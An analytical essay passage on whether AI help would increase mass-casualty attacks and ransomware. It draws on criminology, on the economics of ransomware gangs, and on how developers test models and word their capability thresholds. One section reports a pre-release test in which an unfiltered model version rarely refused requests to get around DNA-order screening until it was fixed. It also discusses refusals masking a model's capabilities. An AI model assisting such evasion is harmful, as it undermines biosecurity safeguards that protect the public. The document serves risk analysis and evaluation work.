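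Applied to AI, this suggests that the same number of malicious people could do more harm, and that much depends on who can stop them. For biology, the guardians include companies that make DNA to order, which can check the orders they receive. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports making these checks compulsory in addition to safeguards on AI. Routine activity theory gives no reason to prefer one kind of guardian to another, and a company that reliably refused such orders would protect against people using any AI model, including the open ones that worry Schneier.

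The third theory is the most reassuring. In *A General Theory of Crime*, Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) hold that a lack of self-control is the essential element of criminality. People who lack it are impulsive, prefer simple tasks and would rather do something physical than mental. Their crimes suit these traits. According to the summary of the theory in DocMcKee's *Michael Gottfredson*, most crimes take little planning or advanced skill and bring immediate rewards.

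If this theory is right, people inclined to crime already have plenty of easy crimes to choose from, and making a hard one somewhat easier will hardly tempt them unless it also becomes quick. An impulsive person could use a model that breaks into a network on request, because it leaves the user almost nothing to do, but would avoid months of laboratory work even with a model as a coach. The theory's obvious weakness is that Gottfredson and Hirschi set out to explain typical offenders. Kaczynski had extraordinary self-control, and one person like him could matter more than many impulsive people who soon lose interest.

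A good deal of evidence indicates that opportunity affects the amount of crime. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, cites a review of 102 studies of measures that made particular crimes harder. In 68 of the studies, the reviewers found that offenders did not switch to other crimes or places, contrary to what critics had expected. Where switching did occur, it never canceled out the whole gain. In one example involving technical skill, criminals in the United States in 1996 were copying the identities of cell phones to make calls at other people's expense, which cost up to $800 million a year. Phone companies changed their systems and the problem went away, with no sign that the criminals had moved to the next most common kind of phone fraud.

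Clarke even claims that easy opportunities can lead people with no previous inclination to crime to commit it, especially at work. He admits that his broader claims need stronger evidence. Most of his examples are thefts and frauds, and a skeptic could fairly say that people set on killing would go to more trouble than people who want free phone calls.

### Britain's gas supply

The best evidence on that point comes from suicide, which most people regard as an act of deep determination. In the 1950s the gas piped into British homes contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s manufacturers began to make the gas from oil instead of coal, which reduced the carbon monoxide. Natural gas from the North Sea, which contains none, then replaced it. The industry made these changes to save money, not to prevent suicide, so they came close to an experiment.

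Some of Felson and Clarke's yearly figures for England and Wales appear below. The last column is the total minus the gas suicides.

| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

From 1963 to 1975 the total number of suicides fell by 35%, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, concluded that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts, without people turning to another method. The figures largely support this conclusion. Gas suicides fell by 2,345 and other suicides rose by 324. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, other methods did not offset about six-sevenths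 of the drop in gas suicides.

The result depends somewhat on the starting year. Between 1958 and 1977 total suicides fell by only 26%, and suicides by other methods rose by almost half as much as gas suicides fell. (Clarke's 2012 article gives 35% for this longer period, but the figure fits only 1963 to 1975.) More than half of the rise in other methods came before 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by just 269, so switching can explain only a minority of the early increase. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that between 1960 and 1971 gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide in the gas fell. Suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups, and in certain groups the rise seemed to offset the fall. Overall suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands during the same transition, which may have hidden any benefit there.

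Still, many people in England and Wales who would have died by a convenient method did not seek out a less convenient one. This counts against the idea that anyone who seriously wants to kill will find a way. It suggests that many people who would use an easy means of mass killing are held back only by the lack of one.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Domestic gas was already in the home and took almost no effort or planning to use, so people could turn to it during a crisis that might soon pass. A person following an AI's instructions for months would have to keep wanting to do harm all that time, and even a very good AI wouldn't make the project as easy as turning on a tap. Suicide also doesn't have to get past the usual defenders, such as police looking for plots or companies checking orders. Finally, the British change removed an option rather than adding one. Felson and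 Clarke say that if removing opportunities reduces crime, adding them must increase it. That is plausible, but the size of the effect could be quite different, because people had known about gas for decades, while someone has to think of a new method of killing before using it.

Guns are a closer comparison in some ways, because the case involves killing other people and a means that is present rather than one that disappeared. In the mid-1980s the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, although rates of most other crimes were similar. Clarke attributes the difference to guns, especially handguns. The two countries differ in other ways that might affect homicide, so this is weaker evidence than the gas figures. Guns are also as quick to use as gas was. Both cases suggest that AI will add most to violence when it leaves the violent person with the least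 to do.

### Engineers in violent groups

Some extremist groups have many educated members, which we would not expect if training restrained people. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and found educational records for 284. Of those, 196 (69%) had at least started higher education, compared with an enrollment rate of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s.

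Of the 178 students and graduates whose subject was known, 78, or 44%, had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. Relative to their numbers, engineers appeared among the extremists three to four times as often as other graduates, and this was true across groups that had little to do with one another.

Engineering courses evidently don't protect people from joining violent movements. Terrorist engineers can still be rare, as Schneier says, even if they are more common than terrorist lawyers. Gambetta and Hertog also stress that militants make up a minuscule share of all engineers. But if a professional code held engineers back, as Schneier suggests, it is hard to see why they would be over-represented among militants. Perhaps the code covers the safety of what engineers build and has little to do with their politics.

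Saudi Arabia was the exception to the pattern. Among 20 Saudi militants whose field of study was known, only two were engineers. Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, that Saudi Arabia was the one Arab country in their sample where engineers had consistently found good jobs. Elsewhere, demanding degrees attracted ambitious students whose prospects collapsed when the economy did. Twenty people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the view that skilled people behave well because they have something to lose. If that view is right, a poor job market can weaken their restraint even without AI.

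Frustration was only part of the explanation. Left-wing extremist groups outside the Muslim world included almost no engineers but many law and humanities students, while engineers did appear on the far right. Gambetta and Hertog think that personality traits such as a strong need for order and clear answers attract people both to engineering and to movements that promise those things. If so, a profession can attract people who are more prone to some kinds of violence and less prone to others.

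Amodei acknowledges the evidence that many terrorists are well educated, but argues that the difficulty of attacks could explain it. If a successful attack takes great ability, nearly everyone who succeeds will have that ability, even if able people are the least likely to want to attack. Similarly, the height of professional basketball players doesn't show that tall people enjoy the game more. He predicts that if attacks no longer require great ability, less able people with the motive will start to appear among the attackers, as they already do among school shooters.

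The logic is sound but only partly fits these data. Gambetta and Hertog counted members of groups, most of whom didn't need advanced skills. Engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical jobs in the groups, and only 15% of those whose role was known made bombs. So the difficulty of the attacks can't explain why there were so many engineers. Gaps in the records might explain some of the high level of education overall, since low-ranking members are less likely to appear in them and may have had less schooling.

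The two researchers' second list fits Amodei's view better. It covered 265 Islamic extremists who lived in Western countries and had carried out or plotted attacks there. Only 33 of them are known to have attended a university, and around a fifth of the cases had a criminal background. They all had the motive and, as far as anyone can tell, most had little advanced training, which makes them much closer to the people Amodei expects AI to empower.

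### A cult with a virologist

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had motive, money and scientists. Seiichi Endo, one of its senior members, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. The cult tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola as weapons. Its nerve gas killed 14 people in the subway and injured many more, but this was far less harm than the group had hoped to cause.

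Amodei, who mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader, takes the failure as a sign of how much expertise a biological attack required. The failure also complicates his fear that an AI could turn anyone into a trained virologist, because Aum already had one, supported by a wealthy organization, and still failed. A lone person with an AI would have the knowledge but not the buildings, money or helpers.

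He answers that the bar is substantially lower now than in 1995. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave another answer in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He said that Aum and al-Qaeda, which had a biological program in the early 2000s, both made stupid mistakes, such as using a harmless strain of a pathogen. He thinks AI could help a person avoid some of these mistakes today.

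That seems likely, but we know only about the mistakes these groups got far enough to make. A group that avoided its first mistake would have gone on to the next stage, where it might have made others. If Montague is right that it is hard to test whether a new agent spreads, good advice would have helped Aum reach that obstacle sooner but not overcome it. Better advice would probably have made Aum more dangerous, but how much more depends on steps it never reached.

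Aum also shows that a group can recruit educated people and then give them a motive to kill, rather than wait for a scientist who already has one. Having AI models refuse to explain virology doesn't prevent this kind of recruitment. But recruiting a scientist takes charisma and time, and it risks someone reporting the group. A group that could rely on an AI would need to persuade fewer people.

### Patience and the rare exception

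Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that bad actors may not use AI this way even if they could. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and their behavior is hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker. It is hard to aim at particular people, and it offers none of the military-style drama that many violent people seem to want. It would also take months, and most disturbed people probably don't have the patience.

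Amodei adds evidence of his own in a footnote. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, then became rarer in the following decades as mass shooters became more common. No new technology explains the change. Killers seem to copy one another, so the popularity of a method depends on more than whether it is available. This weakens any forecast based only on what AI makes possible. It also means that a first successful attack could lead to more, since others could copy it.

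Amodei considers all this flimsy protection. Disturbed people's motives can change for no apparent reason, and some attackers have already used chatbots to help with other kinds of violence. The objection also leaves out ideological terrorists, who can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose biology, and even if such people are extremely rare, one could be enough. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

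Moulange agrees that intent is a barrier but warns against treating it as absolute. He told 80,000 Hours that Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research organization RAND, had testified to a Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. People outside government can't check this, and Moulange didn't say whether the evidence concerned states, groups or individuals.

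Even if one success is enough, an attacker must still meet the other requirements, such as patience, a place to work and the discretion to stay hidden. Suppose that ten people worldwide try each year. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 63%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is about 1%. The same number of people have the motive and try in both cases, but the cases differ in how many of the other requirements AI can help with.

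The patient terrorist is also a stronger example for this view than the disturbed loner with whom Amodei begins, who has the motive but, on most accounts, would give up. In January 2026, Anthropic had in mind someone with a degree in science or engineering who had never studied biology. Anybody who has finished such a degree can follow a long and tedious procedure, and Gambetta and Hertog found engineers in violent groups far more often than chance would predict. For a few of these people, biological skill may have been the main thing they lacked.

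## The view that skill was never the main limit on ransomware

Several cybercrime researchers doubt that an AI able to hack would remove much of an obstacle, because ransomware criminals could already buy the skills they lacked. They think criminals have had more trouble running the business and getting paid.

### Dividing up the work

In 1994 Derek Cornish, who had developed the rational choice perspective with Clarke, proposed that criminologists write out each kind of crime as a script. A script lists every action in order, from preparation to getaway, with the people and tools each one requires and the offender's alternatives. Cornish borrowed the idea from psychologists, who use "script" for the sequence of events people expect in a familiar setting such as a restaurant. The method makes it harder to overlook dull but necessary steps, such as finding somebody to buy a stolen car. In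 2023 Matthijsse and colleagues used it to reconstruct how ransomware groups meet, organize and plan, working from court documents and interviews with experts. According to Phipps and Nurse's *Inside ransomware groups* (2026), one of the study's main findings was that part of the business had become professional.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) recount in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that hackers mostly built their own tools in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some later sold their tools, but the tools were hard to use and buyers needed a lot of help. Sellers found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Separate businesses then formed around single steps, such as breaking into networks or renting out hijacked computers. By the early 2020s, an attacker could get nearly every step of a ransomware attack from someone else.

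| Step | Who supplies it | How they get paid |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a network | Access brokers | A price for each network |
| Writing and updating the ransomware | Programmers working for a core group | Usually a salary |
| Running the payment site and the brand | The core group | Often 10% to 20% of the ransom |
| Spreading through the network, stealing data, bargaining | Affiliates | The rest of the ransom |
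| Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money | Exchanges and laundering networks | A fee |

The best evidence on what a ransomware group pays its staff comes from Conti, one of the largest groups of 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody leaked its internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studies more than 168,000 messages from 463 aliases. In one message, a manager called Mango listed 81 people and a monthly salary budget of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. The 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to learn how it works, averaged about $1,460. Four people on an intelligence team, who presumably looked up victims in public sources, averaged $2,250. This is only one manager's budget, but it suggests that Conti didn't have to pay much for technical specialists.

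Some of Conti's workers didn't know whom they worked for. Conti recruited on ordinary Russian job sites, and one of its recruiters described the business as testing security for big clients. *Crime is boring* argues that cybercrime has become an industry that hands tedious maintenance to poorly paid contractors, and Conti fits that description. Cybercriminals' reputation as brilliant hackers may come partly from public relations. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and argue that they have incentives to present very ordinary events that way. For example, a company that has been attacked looks less careless if its attackers seem highly skilled.

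Affiliates, the partners who carry out the attacks, get most of the money. LockBit, which became the most active group after Conti, let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and asked for 20%. BlackCat, the group behind the Tampa attackers' software, eventually let them keep up to 90%. Payment records suggest that Conti's affiliates also worked on commission. Gray and colleagues examined 32 Bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. At 17, the money was immediately split in two by an exact percentage, with Conti's share ranging from 5% to 40% and most often 20%. Phipps and Nurse write that Conti paid affiliates a fixed wage. Perhaps it paid wages to its own staff and commissions to outsiders.

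Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that access brokers earned only $14 million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. That is equivalent to less than 2% of the $820 million victims paid in ransoms that year. The comparison is rough, because many attackers find their own way in and Chainalysis can't trace every payment. But if a shortage of ways into networks had been limiting ransomware, brokers should have been able to charge more.

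The groups could also work out how much to demand. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit and published the database behind its control panel, including its negotiations with victims. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that affiliates told victims their insurance would cover the ransom, which they knew because they had stolen the insurance contract. Another affiliate quoted a victim's bank balance. These affiliates had stolen the kind of information that Martino had sold to BlackCat attackers.

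Ransomware gangs can also buy laundering services. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the total of more than $82 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransoms that year came to about 1% of the total, so ransomware gangs accounted for only a small part of the laundering industry's business.

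### Trust without courts

Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, managers, street criminals and their protectors. It grew large even though its members have good reason to distrust one another and none of them can take a partner to court.

They manage it partly by checking newcomers. BlackCat interviewed would-be affiliates, and Conti sometimes wanted another criminal to vouch for a recruit. LockBit asked for proof of earlier crimes and for a Bitcoin deposit meant to keep out police and journalists. Groups also punished their members. Conti fined people who did poor work, and LockBit said it had expelled an affiliate who attacked a children's hospital. Groups relied on reputation too. LockBit sponsored writing contests and paid people to get tattoos of its logo, which probably helped with recruiting.

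These arrangements often broke down. In August 2021 a disgruntled Conti affiliate published the group's training materials. After the FBI disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, the group raised its affiliates' share to 90% to keep them. A few months later one of them broke into Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, and the company paid $22 million. BlackCat's leaders kept all of it, including the $19.8 million they would have owed the affiliate at the 90% rate. They posted a fake police seizure notice and shut the group down.

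Criminals also need their victims to trust them, at least enough to pay. A victim can test whether a decryption key works, but nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a stolen file. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they discovered that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid a group called Icarus to delete stolen customer records. Another group then turned up with samples of the data and the names of the victims, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion.

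The share of Coveware's cases in which the victim paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, the lowest on record, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) from Veeam, which owns Coveware. When attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything, 15% of victims paid. Veeam cautions that these cases are not a representative sample, and other sources give higher figures. Chainalysis estimated that 28% of victims paid in 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. In a survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted said they paid. These victims had the strongest reason to pay, which probably explains part of the gap.

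### Plenty of victims, fewer payers

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl set out the case against focusing on hacking skill in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. They argue that ransomware grew in the late 2010s because criminals found better ways to do business. The technology had changed much less, and many elements of the attacks came from programs that criminals had used against bank customers for almost a decade. They list six drivers of the growth:

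1. Criminals switched from individuals to organizations, which could afford larger ransoms.
2. People began running the attacks by hand, choosing what to steal and how much to demand from each victim.
3. Criminals specialized, so attackers could buy what they needed and everyone worked faster.
4. Some groups organized themselves like companies, which allowed them to grow.
5. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect large sums.
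6. Groups built brands, which made them notorious and gave victims some reason to trust them.

Nearly all of this concerns judgment about targets, monetization or management. The second driver is a partial exception, because moving through a company's network by hand takes more technical skill than sending out infected emails and waiting. Ransomware needed many skilled people to grow as it did, and the groups were able to find them.

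Lyne and MacColl also argue that victims aren't scarce. So many organizations have weak security that criminals can always find another victim, and an AI that discovers new software flaws would only add to the supply. They cite a 2023 attack in which a group called Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than a thousand organizations at once. There were signs that the group had trouble managing so many victims.

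The payment figures in Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) support this view. Cl0p had attacked users of GoAnywhere, a program similar to MOVEit, earlier in 2023. That campaign hit 100 to 150 organizations, and nearly 20% paid, or 20 to 30. The MOVEit campaign hit 2,000 to 3,000, and about 2.5% paid, or 50 to 75. Roughly 20 times as many victims therefore produced about two and a half times as many payers. In 2024 Cl0p attacked users of a program called Cleo, and Coveware recorded no payments from several hundred victims. The strain on Cl0p can't explain all of this decline, because some of it must have come from companies learning that paying to have stolen data deleted did them little good. Wider access did bring Cl0p some extra payers in the MOVEit campaign, but far fewer than the number of victims would suggest.

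The same thing happened across the whole business in 2025, when attacks rose by 50% but payments fell by 8%, from $892 million to $820 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Income per attack therefore fell by about 39%. Chainalysis, which made the payment estimates, expects to find more payments and thinks the 2025 total may pass $900 million, which would make the fall in income per attack about a third. The count of attacks is also doubtful, because it relies on what the gangs claim, and LockBit has padded its list of victims. Still, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) shows the rise continuing, with 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier.

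Lyne and MacColl's last point is that criminals rarely innovate for its own sake and keep doing what works until it stops paying. Recent changes in gangs' tactics fit this well, and the gangs made them without any advance in hacking. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom, then 25%, for access to the broadcaster's network. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) attributes such offers to shrinking profits, which push gangs toward victims that can pay large ransoms. Members of another gang, Silent Ransom, have walked into law offices posing as IT staff and copied files from the computers. Large payments from law firms helped raise the average payment Coveware recorded to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, although the median halved to $150,000.

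But if criminals innovate when their income falls, they may now have a reason to seriously consider using AI. Lyne and MacColl expect them to adopt AI agents widely only if existing methods become much less profitable. Total income has held up so far, but payment rates are at a record low and each attack brings in less. This makes Lyne and MacColl's theory less reassuring than it was a few years ago, when more victims paid.

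### How a cybercrime grows

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and his co-authors had already compared cybercriminals to entrepreneurs. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, set out a framework for explaining why some cybercrimes become large industries and others fizzle out. As Hughes and colleagues summarize it, a cybercrime passes through six stages:

1. Preconditions have to exist that make the crime possible at all.
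2. Criminals have to overcome barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment.
3. They look for a way to scale up from the first experiments.
4. They run into bottlenecks that slow this growth.
5. They need defenders to be absent or ineffective.
6. Eventually the crime reaches saturation, for instance because too many criminals compete for the same victims.

Ransomware's preconditions included cryptocurrency and companies that couldn't work without their computers. Affiliate programs let it scale up. Negotiating with thousands of victims was a bottleneck for Cl0p, and falling income per attack looks like an early sign of saturation. Technical skill matters mainly in the second stage, scaling up. An AI that made hacking easy would let more people through that stage, but they would then face the same bottlenecks as everyone else, and more competition.

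Cybercriminals also have trouble paying for research. They can't raise money from investors, so they have to fund anything new from last month's profits. The researchers wrote on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that cybercriminals are running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hughes and colleagues agree that the criminal underground invents very little. They think the main obstacles to growth are often administration, dealing with customers and cashing out.

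Spam is the best-measured example of this kind of bottleneck. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected the web addresses advertised in close to a billion spam messages, ordered drugs, fake watches and pirated software from the sites, and recorded which banks processed the card payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer could replace a web address or a server quickly and cheaply, but opening a new merchant account could take weeks. Pressure on a few banks could therefore have hurt the whole trade, and better-written emails would not have helped a spammer whose bank had closed the account.

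Cryptocurrency removed that bottleneck for ransomware, since nobody needs a merchant account to receive Bitcoin. Some concentration remains, and more than 90% of the Conti and related payments that Gray and colleagues identified came from just two sources, the American exchange Gemini and an unidentified cluster of addresses. But these are where victims or their negotiators bought Bitcoin, and a victim can easily buy it elsewhere. At LockBit, Castaño and colleagues traced money from seven ransom addresses to two collecting addresses at known exchanges. Seven is a small number, but police could watch those exchanges regardless of how the attacker had broken in.

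### What it would be worth to do without partners

Criminals pay for the help they get, so an AI that replaced a partner could still matter to them. The direct saving is modest, since an affiliate who gives the core group 20% of each ransom would earn a quarter more by keeping the whole ransom.

Avoiding betrayal might be worth more. A partner can steal the ransom, as BlackCat's leaders did, publish the group's manuals, or talk to the police, as Goldberg eventually did. If each of four partners independently had a 10% chance of exposing an operation in a given year, the chance that none of them would expose it that year would be only about 66%. An attacker who worked alone with an AI would avoid that risk, but might make mistakes that a more experienced partner would have caught.

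The market was also never open to everyone. When Conti advertised for hackers on a criminal forum, it required them to speak Russian. Groups that demand proof of earlier crimes shut out people who haven't committed any. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) measured what criminals could buy on anonymous online markets and found most parts of the process on sale, but often with little choice and modest trade. These limits are the best reason to doubt that skill never mattered. People with the right contacts could hire skilled help, but others may have given up without leaving any trace in the data. People without those contacts can ask an AI for help instead.

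LockBit's entry program gives some idea of how such people might do. For $777, newcomers could skip the usual checks and use professional ransomware. In the leaked database, 62 of the 75 accounts were labeled "newbie". The database also held 208 negotiation chats from a little over four months, but in many the victim never replied. Castaño and colleagues found 25 different Bitcoin addresses in the chats. Only 19 had received any money, about 6.8 bitcoins in all, or roughly $600,000 at the time. If most of the chats belonged to real attacks, LockBit's affiliates could get into networks but usually couldn't get paid. Some victims may have paid in Monero, which is harder to trace. A more trusted group might also have done better, because police had badly damaged LockBit's reputation the year before.

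Other evidence suggests that attackers can manage without a well-known group. People working alone or in very small groups accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first, and more than any single gang. Veeam doesn't attribute the rise to AI. Victims should be less willing to pay these attackers because they have no brand, but brands may matter less now that victims know LockBit broke its promises.

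Ransomware criminals' income is a poor measure of the harm they do. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record, about three times what all ransomware victims paid that year. A victim that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. If AI made break-ins easier and drew in many incompetent extortionists who rarely got paid, most would presumably give up after a while, but they could do a lot of damage to companies and hospitals first. Lyne and MacColl's argument is therefore better at explaining what criminals will bother to do than at showing a limit on the harm they can cause.

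### Terrorists have no such market

Little of this applies to someone who wants to kill large numbers of people. A ransomware group can serve dozens of affiliates, who attack hundreds of companies a year, and the income supports full-time programmers, brokers and launderers. Hardly anyone wants to buy a pathogen that could start an epidemic, and a customer who used one successfully might not buy another, so a specialist couldn't make a living from selling them.

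Someone selling a biological weapon couldn't rely on reputation either. Affiliates could judge LockBit by whether its software had worked for others and whether it had paid them. A weapons seller would have no record of successful attacks, and the buyer couldn't safely test the product. The buyer would also have good reason to suspect that the seller was an undercover agent.

Ransomware gangs have also benefited from governments that leave them alone. When BlackCat dropped its other restrictions, it still forbade attacks on Russia and its neighbors, presumably to avoid trouble with the authorities there. A group that sold the means for a deliberate pandemic could not protect itself that way, because the disease could spread to the country sheltering it.

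For these reasons, a would-be mass killer is much more likely than a would-be extortionist to lack a necessary skill and have nowhere to buy it. An AI that supplied the skill could therefore make a larger difference to the killer.

Terrorists can still get some things from others, mostly from legal businesses that don't know what they are helping with, such as the companies that filled orders containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Conti's programmers believed a similar kind of cover story, that they were testing security for big clients. A group planning a biological attack could try to deceive contract laboratories in the same way, but it would have to split up the work so that no one laboratory could guess its purpose, and that takes a good deal of expertise.

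## The view that tests should score single skills

People who favor single-skill scores think decisions about safeguards should rest on what an AI company can measure before it releases a model. Within days, the company can find out what the model can do, but it can't settle what limits serious crime before the release.

### Three weeks before a release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, tested OpenAI's flagship model before its release on November 17, 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered its first findings four days later and finished the report on November 13. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices would not have fit into that schedule.

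The speed was useful because SecureBio found a problem. It tested one version of the model without OpenAI's separate biology filters, asking it to help get around the checks DNA companies make on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had often refused such requests even without the filters, but this one rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time.

Even quick tests take up staff time. Anthropic had planned to repeat its full set of tests every three months. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that it lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

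A developer has no comparable way to measure how many people want to cause harm. Some of the best evidence may be in classified records, and people hide their intentions. A wrong guess also matters less when comparing models, because a developer that assumes 1,000 would-be attackers when there are 10,000 will be wrong by the same factor for every model it tests. A better guess therefore wouldn't show whether the new model is more dangerous than the last. This reasoning fails if a model makes an attack so easy that more people want to try.

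The last argument for single-skill scores is that waiting for complete proof is dangerous. Only a successful attack completely proves that someone can meet every requirement. Victims and police document successful ransomware attacks every year, so a developer who waited for that proof would learn something, but only after people had been harmed. For a deliberate pandemic, the first proof would be the catastrophe itself, so the argument is much stronger for pathogens than for ransomware.

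### What a failed test rules out

Suppose that certain people can pass one step of an attack only with a model's help, and let $p$ be their chance of passing it once they get that far. Nobody completes the attack without that step, so

$$P(\text{success}) \le p$$

If $p$ is 1%, at most 1% of their attempts can succeed, however easy the other steps are. If $p$ is 95%, their chance of success could be anything from zero to 95%. So a low score on one necessary step limits the whole chain, but we can infer very little about the chain from a high score.

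The rule-out argument makes single-skill tests powerful when models do badly on them. If a model can't explain a necessary step, a developer can conclude that it won't turn an amateur into a bioterrorist, even without knowing anything about the attacker's money, patience or friends. In October 2024 Anthropic made this kind of reasoning a requirement, saying it would make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from its danger thresholds.

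The argument works only if the step is necessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past the DNA companies' checks. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But the checks may not be much of an obstacle, since nearly all the companies in the MIT study filled the 1918 flu order. Anthropic also doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically, and plans to drop the test.

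The attacker must also have no other source for the step. Aum Shinrikyo had its own virologist, so a model that couldn't help with virology could still have helped the cult with engineering or logistics. Failing a virology test shows that a model can't teach an amateur everything the attack requires, but the model might still help a specialist who lacks something else.

Finally, the testers have to get the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know, so Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic 2026). A criminal with more time might get better results from the model than the testers did. Anthropic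 once tried to leave a margin for such improvement, equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of a model's training, but found that it couldn't predict these margins with confidence.

### How companies word their thresholds

Developers tie safeguards to test results through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add protection. The current version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons.

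A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new ones. For this second threshold, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. With the model, the team could do all the work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

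The phrase "primary barrier" implies a claim about what limits harm. If Montague is right that the hardest part is gathering real-world data on whether a new agent spreads, a model could replace the specialist and the team would still be stuck. The threshold would then trigger too early, which is safer than triggering too late.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels". Either company may have revised its wording since, though OpenAI still uses its two levels in its newest ratings.

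| Threshold | What it covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Obtaining or making a weapon and using it, by people with basic technical training | Intent, money, somewhere to work, staying hidden |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Design, testing, production and dissemination, by a well-funded team | Intent, money, staff, staying hidden |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Enabling novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Intent, materials, using the weapon, staying hidden |
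| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carrying out a new kind of attack from a stated goal | Intent, choice of goal, avoiding arrest, monetization |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Helping actors with low to medium resources, in set scenarios, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Whatever the scenarios assume about attackers |

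All of these thresholds concern technical skill, and none mentions monetization. That omission is reasonable for thresholds aimed at mass harm but would be a serious gap in one aimed at ransomware. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models' hacking ability and restricts their use for hacking.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. Google DeepMind's wording is a partial exception, because it refers to expected harm. But to apply it, the company still has to decide what to assume about attackers in its scenarios, and it can't determine that by testing the model.

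### When models pass

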